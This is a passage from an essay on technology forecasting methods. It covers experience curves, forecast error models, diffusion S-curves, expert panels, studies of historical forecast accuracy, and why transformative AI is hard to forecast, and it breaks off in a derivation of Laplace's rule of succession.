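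Suppose that each doubling of cumulative solar production cuts the price by 20 percent and that production doubles every two years. The price then falls by 10.6 percent a year, almost exactly what Moore's law gave for solar cells. If growth slows so that a doubling takes four years, Wright's law predicts a fall of only 5.4 percent a year, whereas Moore's law predicts no change in the rate. If Wright's law describes the real cause, a government can make solar power cheaper sooner by buying more of it, but if Moore's law does, the government would pay more by buying early without making prices fall any faster.

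The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g and cost falls exponentially at a rate a, then cost follows Wright's law with exponent b = a/g, whatever the real cause of the decline. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out decades ago, and *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) confirmed it with data on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer.

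Nagy and colleagues also *backtested* six formulas, meaning they applied them to past data to see what each would have predicted. They had between 10 and 39 years of data for each technology. For each point in the data, they fitted the formulas to the years before it and forecast the years after it. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on annual production alone, which attributes falling costs to economies of scale, did worse over short periods. One that combined annual and cumulative production did worse over long periods, probably because its extra parameter let it fit chance patterns in the past data. A third, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fit the past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

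Accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The slightly better accuracy of Wright's law is also less useful than it looks, because the law predicts the cost at a given level of production. In a backtest the researcher knows how much the industry went on to produce, but someone forecasting the price of solar cells in 2040 has to forecast production first. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. The two laws it compared usually made errors of similar size in the same direction, so agreement between them is little extra evidence that a forecast is right.

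### How far off a trend forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond turned Moore's law into a forecast with a known margin of error. They treated the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*: each year it changes by a fixed amount, μ, plus a random shock. These shocks are permanent, unlike measurement errors around a fixed line. If a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost.

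The simplest version assumes that the shocks have variance K² and are unrelated to one another. If y(0) is the logarithm of today's cost, then t years from now it will be

y(0) + μt + (sum of t shocks)

The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it by averaging the last m yearly changes. If the estimate is μ̂, the forecast is y(0) + μ̂t, and the error is

(μ − μ̂)t + (sum of t shocks)

The variances of unrelated shocks add up, so the shocks contribute tK². The average of m changes has variance K²/m. Multiplying the error in that average by t multiplies its variance by t², which gives t²K²/m. Past shocks are unrelated to future ones, so the two contributions also add up:

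error variance = K²(t + t²/m)

With ten past changes to learn from (m = 10), the error variance grows like this:

| Years ahead | From future shocks | From misjudging the trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 K² | 0.1 K² | 1.1 K² |
| 5 | 5 K² | 2.5 K² | 7.5 K² |
| 10 | 10 K² | 10 K² | 20 K² |
| 20 | 20 K² | 40 K² | 60 K² |

With only ten past changes to estimate the trend from, the variance is eight times larger at 20 years than at five, so the typical error, which is its square root, is about 2.8 times larger. For solar cells, where K is about 0.15, a forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 after five years and about 3.2 after 20. Most of the error over short periods comes from future shocks, but once the forecast covers a longer period than the data, most of it comes from having the wrong slope.

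The formula assumes K is known. If a forecaster estimates K from the same few years, the error variance is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. This makes the variance 29 percent larger with ten past changes and twice as large with five.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five past changes. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. In most of the technologies, a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, so deviations built up more quickly than in the simple version, which treated the shocks as unrelated. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors fitted the real ones well.

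For solar cells, they had 33 past price changes and estimated about a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. If they had assumed that shocks were unrelated to one another, the same data would have given just over 1 percent. Their corrected formula gives a central forecast of 15 cents a watt for 2030, with a 95 percent range of roughly 2 cents to $1.20. That range is wide for one of the steadiest and best-documented trends in energy, but the forecast still supports the conclusion that the price would very probably fall.

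Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies from the test, including nuclear electricity, because these had not clearly become cheaper over the whole period. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave out nuclear power. The measured errors therefore probably understate the risk for a new technology, which might not keep improving. Over the longest periods, progress was also slightly slower than forecast, though few data series were long enough to check this.

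### S-curves and diffusion

Costs can fall by the same percentage for a long time, but adoption cannot keep growing exponentially, because no product can have more than the whole market. Forecasters of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology among its users, therefore usually fit an S-curve. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off. A common version is the logistic curve:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − h)))

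L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and h is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The percentage growth rate at any moment is k(1 − s/L), which is close to k at first and falls to zero as adoption approaches the ceiling.

Forecasters most need to know the ceiling, but early data contain almost no information about it. Suppose a product has 1 percent of the market. It is growing at 99 percent of its maximum rate if it will eventually take the whole market, and at 95 percent if it will stall at 20 percent. Sales figures are too noisy to distinguish the two cases, although the first leads to five times as many users.

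Besides their price forecast, Farmer and Lafond made one that shows what can go wrong. They extended the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They gave no error estimates and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. In 2024 solar power supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of the energy people use. Adoption has also outpaced forecasts. In *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) reviewed five decades of American forecasts and found that manufacturers adopted the internet in the 1990s much faster than forecasters had expected, while the integration technologies of the 1980s fell short of expectations.

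Performance can also follow an S-curve, because a design may approach a physical limit. Propeller aircraft stopped getting much faster, but by then engineers had the jet engine. A series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can look like a single exponential trend. Forecasters who study only the current design may therefore predict a slowdown that never comes. Relying only on the long trend requires assuming that another design will be ready in time.

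### Expert panels and scenarios

Many questions about technology have no data series to extend, so forecasters ask experts. When experts meet as a panel, a confident or senior member can sway the rest, and people may be reluctant to change their minds in public. RAND developed the *Delphi technique* in the 1950s and 1960s to deal with these problems.

The experts answer separately over several rounds, as in the 2020 study of AI forecasting. Between rounds, they see a summary of the answers. If the question is when a certain kind of battery will go on sale, the summary might give the median date and the range containing the middle half of the answers, often with anonymous reasons from the people who gave the earliest and latest dates. The rounds usually continue until the answers stop changing much.

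The answers usually move closer together. This may be because people learned from one another's reasons, or because those with unusual views gave in to the majority without hearing a good argument. The spread of the final answers is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the forecast is.

Delphi forecasts have rarely been tested over decades. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes one such test, which began in 1981. Forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about one time in 20, so the result is encouraging, but 18 questions is a small sample.

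A *scenario* is a detailed, internally consistent account of how the future might unfold. Planners normally write several to check whether a plan would survive all of them. In the early 1970s, Shell's planners used scenarios to prepare managers for a sharp rise in the oil price. Scenarios can draw attention to events that a trend line leaves out, but they are easy to mistake for forecasts. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 33 percent chance.

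### How judgmental and long-range forecasts have turned out

Studies of old predictions go back to at least the 1970s. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

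The most famous list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, which names 100 technical innovations as "very likely" in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate the forecasts. The panel, which had eight members according to the futures blog AndyHinesight, judged fewer than half of them to be both good and timely. Because Kahn and Wiener had called all 100 very likely, this result suggests that they were badly overconfident.

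The 1967 forecasts were much more accurate on computers and communication, where about 80 percent were right. Albright attributes this to the fact that these technologies' capabilities were already rising steadily and their costs falling, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because computing may also have received more money or faced fewer legal and physical obstacles than, say, transport.

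A larger project for the US Department of Defense extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises Carie Mullins's 2012 report on the project. Of the forecasts, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and analysts managed to check 1,055 against later evidence. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess, and forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. Mullins could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, which means that much of the variation in accuracy came from chance or from factors that the team had not recorded.

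Mullins also worked on a related journal article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It looked at nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Expert judgement best predicted whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods best predicted when. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for those 11 or more years ahead.

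A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A five-year forecast had a three-year window, and a 20-year forecast had a 12-year window. The long-range forecasts did much worse even though their windows were wider. The 14 percent success rate doesn't mean that the other 86 percent of predicted technologies never arrived, because a forecast could also fail if the event came too early. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it.

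Kott and Perconti reached a much more optimistic conclusion about long-range forecasts. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists and technologists scored the statements from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average score was 0.76. Statements about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles.

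This is compatible with the low success rate that Fye and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different things. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology would exist by 2020, so one that arrived in 2005 counted as a full success. A technology counted as existing if any developed country had a tested system, offered one for sale or was using one experimentally. Kott and Perconti also removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made" and left out statements too vague to judge. A forecaster could therefore score well by naming technologies that armies were already developing. For example, one statement was that a tank munition would be laser-guided.

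The study is still useful to a research manager deciding which technologies to fund. It is less useful for preparing against surprises, because Kott and Perconti did not count important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention. A forecaster who made three safe predictions and missed the decisive weapon of the period would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti regard the failure to count such misses as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study and of the literature in general.

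Its clearest result is the gap in accuracy between forecasts about information technologies and forecasts about physical ones. Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made a generation earlier, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. The pattern seems real, though all three studies covered a period when computing improved unusually steadily.

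### Why these studies support few conclusions

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined such studies to learn how far Open Philanthropy should rely on its own forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that he could learn very little from them. He also commissioned a follow-up to Fye's study, by the same researchers, on long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from as well.

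Many old forecasts were too vague to check. Someone predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate a reliable forecast would be. In contrast, a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check if nobody collected the right figures. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources available for checking it counted only people aged 15 and over, and the two sources' figures differed substantially.

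The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Even a high success rate means little unless the questions were hard. Anyone could have predicted in 2019 that the world would have more than five billion people in 2029. A fair test would compare the experts' forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the previous trend or polling educated members of the public at the same time. Most studies have no such comparison. Fye and Mullins compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses, but Muehlhauser did not find their version of a random guess convincing, which weakens the finding that most methods beat chance.

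The methods are also hard to compare because nobody assigned questions to them at random. Forecasters extrapolate when they have a good trend, which is often when the future is easiest to predict, and turn to experts when they have no data. Extrapolation could therefore have the better record even if it were no more accurate than expert judgement on the same questions. Muehlhauser adds that many forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate, since nobody planned to check the results.

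These objections equally undermine Kott and Perconti's claim that long-range forecasts can be quite accurate and the claim that forecasting beyond ten years is hopeless. Most of them don't apply to the backtests of Moore's and Wright's laws, because the researchers used exact quantities, applied every formula to the same data and could measure each error. They could do this because they studied a narrow question, the future cost of products that already existed.

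### When the tools work

Trend forecasting needs a measure that means the same thing over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product in 1960 and 2020, so its price can show whether power stations have improved. The price of a television set is much less informative, because a modern set does far more than an old one. When a product changes like this, the slope of its price trend reflects both technical progress and changes in what people are buying. Farmer and Lafond included televisions anyway, since dropping every questionable series would have left them with little data.

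A long series also helps, because most of the error in a distant forecast comes from misjudging the slope. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the simple formula gives an error variance of 60K² with 10 past changes and 30K² with 40. More history cannot reduce it below 20K², the part that comes from future shocks. In the backtests, longer histories reduced the errors roughly as the theory predicted, up to 16 yearly changes, the most that Farmer and Lafond could test on a reasonable number of technologies. More history helps only if the old data come from the same process, so decades of propeller aircraft speeds would be a poor basis for estimating how fast jets will improve.

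Finally, a forecaster needs data on many similar technologies to estimate how often such trends break. Thirty-three yearly changes in the price of solar cells are enough to estimate a slope, but they contain only one non-overlapping 20-year period on which to test a 20-year forecast. To get more tests, Farmer and Lafond pooled dozens of technologies and assumed that all of them followed the same kind of random process, with different speeds and amounts of noise. They call this a bold assumption, and their backtests support it for products such as chemicals, electronics and solar cells. For a technology with no close relatives, a forecaster can still extend the trend but has to guess the margin of error.

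## Whether transformative AI is a different kind of forecasting problem

Solar cells resemble other manufactured products closely enough that Farmer and Lafond could use the errors in thousands of past forecasts to estimate the error in a new one. Transformative AI may not resemble any other technology that closely. Four claims support this view: no single measure tracks a technology this general, history offers only two or three comparable transformations, AI can do the research that improves it, and nobody knows what measured level of ability would cause the transformation.

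The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world profoundly. If they are right, forecasters can learn a lot from how earlier technologies spread, but otherwise that history will make forecasters too confident that they have plenty of time.

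### Measuring a general technology

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think AI is harder to forecast than most technologies partly because it is so broad. Self-driving cars, synthetic media and personalised medicine all use AI, but no common scale measures progress in all of them. Some branches of AI might each become a *general-purpose technology*, economists' term for one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Computer chess was easier to forecast because chess players already had a widely accepted rating, whereas no such rating exists for high-level machine intelligence. The methods psychologists use to measure human intelligence don't carry over to machines.

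No single number captured the progress of electricity either, because it lit houses, drove machines and carried messages, but people could still follow its spread with several narrower measures. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises figures from the economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 paper is the standard account of electrification. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories.

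The comparison only partly works, because a kilowatt-hour can do the same work in a bakery as in a steel mill, whereas an AI system's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. The main unknown with AI is what a system can do. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the American bar exam. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models recall well, and is a poor measure of the skills lawyers use in practice. They also criticise a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of parity by 2040, but the question defines parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

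Both sides therefore agree that benchmarks are a poor guide to the transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather measure how much people use AI and what they use it for. This is a sensible way to track economic effects, but it would miss a powerful system that a company used only in its own laboratory.

### Too few past cases

The definition of transformative AI leaves only two past cases, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, or three if the appearance of modern humans is included. These are too few to show much about how such events vary. Even in Farmer and Lafond's simple model of prices, the error variance is not finite when a forecaster must estimate the noise from only three past changes.

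Forecasters can get more cases by widening the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which they take a base rate. One wider class is general-purpose technologies, which had fairly similar delays before large productivity gains. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity statistics. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, interviewed for Krugman's *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, recalls David's finding that companies started installing electric motors in the 1880s but saw no big gains until 30 or 40 years later. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* describes the same pattern for computers. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity surged only in the late 1990s.

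A forecaster can take the delay of 30 to 50 years from history and apply it to AI, but still has to choose a starting date. If the delay began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, large gains would arrive between 2052 and 2072. If it began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, they would arrive between 2042 and 2062. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956 gives 1986 to 2006, which is clearly wrong.

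The wider class also includes technologies that differ from AI in ways that may matter. None of them could do research or take over a whole job that required judgement. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that AI's effects might be gradual at first whether or not it resembles past technologies, so gradual effects don't show a resemblance. This is correct, but it removes only one argument for using the class. A forecaster who rejects every reference class has to rely on a theory of how AI will develop, and nobody has tested such theories on a past transformation.

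### When a technology can do its own research

Unlike an electric motor, AI can help design a better version of itself. It can write code, run experiments and read papers, which is much of what AI researchers do. If AI did enough of this work, each improvement could help bring about the next one sooner.

Computers have helped design computers for decades, and nobody could lay out a modern chip by hand. Each generation of chips depended on software running on the previous one, and the result was steady exponential progress. AI would differ in the share of the work that machines do. Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation need not mean faster progress, because if research problems keep getting harder, companies may need to automate more of the work just to maintain the current pace. They still think planners should revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI substantially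 automates more than half of AI research.

The speed of such a feedback loop depends partly on how much harm mistakes can do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games by playing against itself, because both improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which engineers used to improve the software again. This took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because developers could not safely expand their road tests as quickly as AlphaZero could play more games.

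AI research probably falls somewhere between the two. Most of it happens on computers, and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. But large experiments use expensive chips and can run for weeks, so an AI researcher couldn't try millions of them overnight. An important part of the disagreement is therefore how much of the work depends on large experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in their September 2025 follow-up *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that even if the loop runs quickly, AI cannot overcome external obstacles to its use by improving its own technical design. At the time, they also thought AI was nowhere close to improving itself this way. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement. How far AI research has been automated is therefore among the most useful things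 for both sides to watch.

### The missing threshold

A solar forecaster can pick a price, such as 41 cents a watt, and calculate when the trend will reach it. Forecasters can't do the same for transformative AI, because no one knows which benchmark score or amount of computing power would be enough.

Not knowing what level of AI ability would be transformative matters less when ability is rising quickly. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every year, and transformation requires somewhere between 10 and 1,000 times today's level. The lower level is about 3.3 years away and the higher one about ten, so a forecaster who knew the trend perfectly would still be uncertain by almost seven years. If the measure doubled only every four years, the gap would be about 27 years. This assumes that some score on the measure is enough for transformation, which may not be true if the measure leaves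 out an essential ability.

The usual comparison with solar prices is also slightly unfair because the question about AI is harder, which explains some of the apparent difference between AI and solar power. Asking when solar cells will cost 41 cents a watt is like asking when an AI will score 90 percent on a particular test. The solar equivalent of transformative AI would be something like solar power replacing most fossil fuels. Nobody knows the price at which that would happen either, since it also depends on storage, power grids and politics. Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation of solar adoption was far too optimistic even though solar cells kept getting cheaper.

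### The argument that adoption sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, the decision by a person or firm to adopt them, and their diffusion through society. A company might invent a much better language model in a few months, but other factors limit the speed of the later stages. Their prediction that the largest effects will take decades is therefore compatible with rapid progress in capabilities. Some readers moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this in their follow-up, because they had never predicted that progress would stall.

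Their main historical example is the electrified factory. According to David, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Electrification at first made factories only slightly more efficient. The large gains came after owners redesigned the whole factory around the production line, changing the building, the organisation of work, and how they hired and trained people. Firms had to discover the best arrangements by experiment, industry by industry.

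Adoption can be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 cases where machine learning was used to make decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as crime or child maltreatment, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe the kind of failure that gives hospitals good reason to be cautious. A tool sold by the medical software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly "predicting" diagnoses that doctors had already made.

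People may adopt AI quickly without using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25 percent during the hours when people used AI. If they used it for 20 percent of their hours with the same gain, productivity would rise by about 5 percent. A change comparable to the Industrial Revolution would require AI to do far more in each hour, or to work without people.

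The follow-up gives other examples of the gap between access and use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the early users were just trying it out of curiosity.

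If adoption sets the pace, forecasting transformative AI becomes a more familiar problem, but still a hard one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that technical progress is easier to predict than social effects. Their example is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about what 2026 would look like. They found his technical predictions "eerily accurate" and his social ones mostly wrong, an assessment he accepted. Wise found the same pattern in American forecasts from 1890 to 1940.

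Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, but they have not attached probabilities to their views. They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think the outcome depends too much on human choices. Their position is coherent, but nobody will be able to score most of their forecast.

#### Could capable AI speed up its own adoption?

People who expect rapid change reply that the history of electricity may not apply to a technology that can help with its own adoption. As Sarma and colleagues describe the argument, a sufficiently capable AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems firms have when they start using it. Competition between firms and countries would add pressure to adopt it.

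The electrified factory is a good test of this reply. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI might work out a better floor plan and train the staff to use it, which could remove much of the trial and error that delayed the gains from electricity. It would do less to speed up putting up a building, testing a drug on patients or passing a law. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition to these obstacles, and argues that people are too quick to assume that competition will remove them.

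The reply is therefore strongest for work that people do entirely on computers, especially if new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start. It is weaker for hospitals, construction and government. It also doesn't specify how capable AI would have to be before any of this happened, so forecasters cannot derive a date from it.

#### What the adoption evidence shows

Both sides can find support in recent figures. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with the help of Claude, reports from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that 88 percent of organisations had adopted AI. Generative AI reached 53 percent of the adult population within three years of ChatGPT's launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But Narayanan and Kapoor object that such counts of users don't measure how much people use AI, and they note that buying a computer was far more expensive than opening a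 chatbot.

The evidence on output gives more support to the slow view. The commentator Hanania thinks forecasts of rapid technical progress have clearly been right, but is puzzled by the lack of disruption and asks where the growth and job losses are. A 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues cites research from Denmark that found minimal effects on the wider economy, though its data end in early 2024. It also cites a Boston Consulting Group experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities but performed substantially worse on a task outside them.

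Economists have proposed a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money reorganising themselves and see the benefits only later. Weak effects now would be expected whether AI were going to transform the economy slowly or have a large effect only after passing some higher level of ability, so this evidence does not settle the question. Figures on how many hours of work people hand over entirely to AI would be more informative than user counts or total output.

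### Sudden jumps in past technologies

A technology's capabilities may jump suddenly even if its adoption is slow. AI Impacts searched for historical jumps and measured their size in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if the longest bridge span had been growing by one metre a year and a new bridge beat the record by 150 metres, the jump would be worth about 150 years. AI Impacts called a jump *moderate* if it was worth 10 to 100 years, *large* if it was worth at least 100, and *robust* if the researchers judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

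AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had a jump worth at least ten years of progress, and 15 had one worth at least a hundred. The investigation traced these jumps to 63 events, but only ten produced a jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missiles and a high-temperature superconductor. Another five produced moderate robust jumps. For the remaining 48, the earlier trend was too unclear to say that anything remarkable had happened.

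These counts show that very large jumps happen, but they don't give the chance of one in AI. AI Impacts was looking for cases of potentially discontinuous progress, so a random sample of technologies would probably contain fewer jumps. The size of a jump also depends on the trend the researcher assumes. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the trend was accelerating towards infinity, as data on British warships suggest. A jump may also have little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years.

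The cases are more useful for showing how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump. Early aeroplanes became faster year by year, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they first did so in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Intercontinental missiles were similar, because a missile must travel extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

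AI could have a similar threshold in reliability. A firm may be unable to leave a job to an AI that makes a serious mistake every day, however fast and cheap it is. Once the AI is reliable enough to work alone, years of improvement in speed and cost could take effect almost at once. Forecasters would see the change coming only if they were measuring reliability.

### Nuclear energy in the 1930s

Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic jump in the study. The power of explosives, relative to the same weight of TNT, had risen from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Extending the old trend exponentially would have put that level more than 5,000 years away.

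Expert judgement was not much more reliable. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". That year, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction might release the energy, but he didn't know of any element that could sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945. A forecaster who polled physicists in 1933 would have found little reason to expect a bomb within 12 years.

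The case supports the view that neither trends nor experts are reliable when a technology is really new. It also shows how quickly a good theory can help. Once physicists understood fission, they could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need and aim for that threshold, but AI researchers have no comparable theory.

Grace lists several features that might explain why nuclear weapons arrived so suddenly. They used a new source of energy, needed a critical mass of material and received about $23 billion of investment in 2018 dollars. By the time people understood that they were possible, a huge effort to build them was already worthwhile. AI has received even more investment, with $285.9 billion of private funding in the United States in 2025 alone, according to the AI Index figures that Shimabukuro reports. But people have been working towards human-level AI since the 1950s, so it has had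 much longer to develop gradually.

Physics may not be the whole explanation either. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the technical achievement. Someone who knew about the American factories could have seen the bomb coming several years ahead. For AI, data centre construction similarly indicates how much computing power will be available, but not what that power will be enough to do.

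### British output in 1750

A forecaster in 1750 would have faced a slower version of the problem. Suppose British output had been growing by 0.7 percent a year, and the forecaster extended that trend to predict that output would double by 1850. If growth stayed at 0.7 percent until 1800 and then rose to 2 percent, the forecast would be correct for the first 50 years, but output in 1850 would be 3.8 times its 1750 level, almost twice the forecast. The forecaster could not have learned from those 50 years of accurate predictions that growth was about to rise.

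Looking at the technology would not have helped much. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines since 1712, but in 1750 nobody could have said how efficient an engine had to be to transform the economy. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam brought significant gains only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy (reported in IMF 2025).

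The forecaster in 1750 therefore had no way to measure the coming transformation, at most one or two earlier cases to learn from, and no known threshold. These difficulties seem to come from forecasting any transformation, whatever technology causes it. Automated research is the best candidate for a difficulty that AI would add. The Industrial Revolution took generations, so people had time to notice that the old trend had ended. If AI speeds up its own development, people may have much less time to notice.

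Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the history of earlier general-purpose technologies is relevant, particularly to how quickly AI will affect the economy. But that history cannot settle how fast AI will improve if machines do most of the research, because no earlier technology did that. Self-driving cars fall between a steady price trend and a completely new kind of forecasting problem. Their developers could compare them with human drivers, but progress still took much longer than one might have expected from a successful demonstration.

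| | Solar cell prices | Self-driving cars | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Price per watt | Crashes or human interventions per mile, which vary with roads and weather | Benchmarks, computing power and hours of use, which each miss part of the target |
| Past cases | Dozens of products with falling costs | A few, such as aircraft autopilots and driverless trains, which work in simpler surroundings | Two or three transformations, or a larger number of less similar technologies |
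| Feedback into its own improvement | Producers learn from experience, but the cells do no research | Driving provides data for better software, but safety limits the pace | AI can do some of the research, with an effect that depends on how much |
| Known threshold | Yes, for any stated price | Partly: safer than a human driver, though regulators and the public must accept the evidence | No agreed level on any measure |

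## Estimates from base rates and the history of economic growth

Before looking at any AI system, a forecaster can ask how often similar events have happened. One starting estimate comes from how long people have tried to build human-level AI without success, and another from how the growth of the world economy has changed over thousands of years. The forecaster can then revise these estimates based on what current systems can do. Forecasters disagree about the right reference class, the set of past cases to compare with, so most of the work is choosing one.

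### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. A forecaster can treat AI the same way, with each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

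1/(n + 2)

It is as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. To get the chance that the next m trials all fail, multiply the separate chances of failure:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The terms in between cancel. The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

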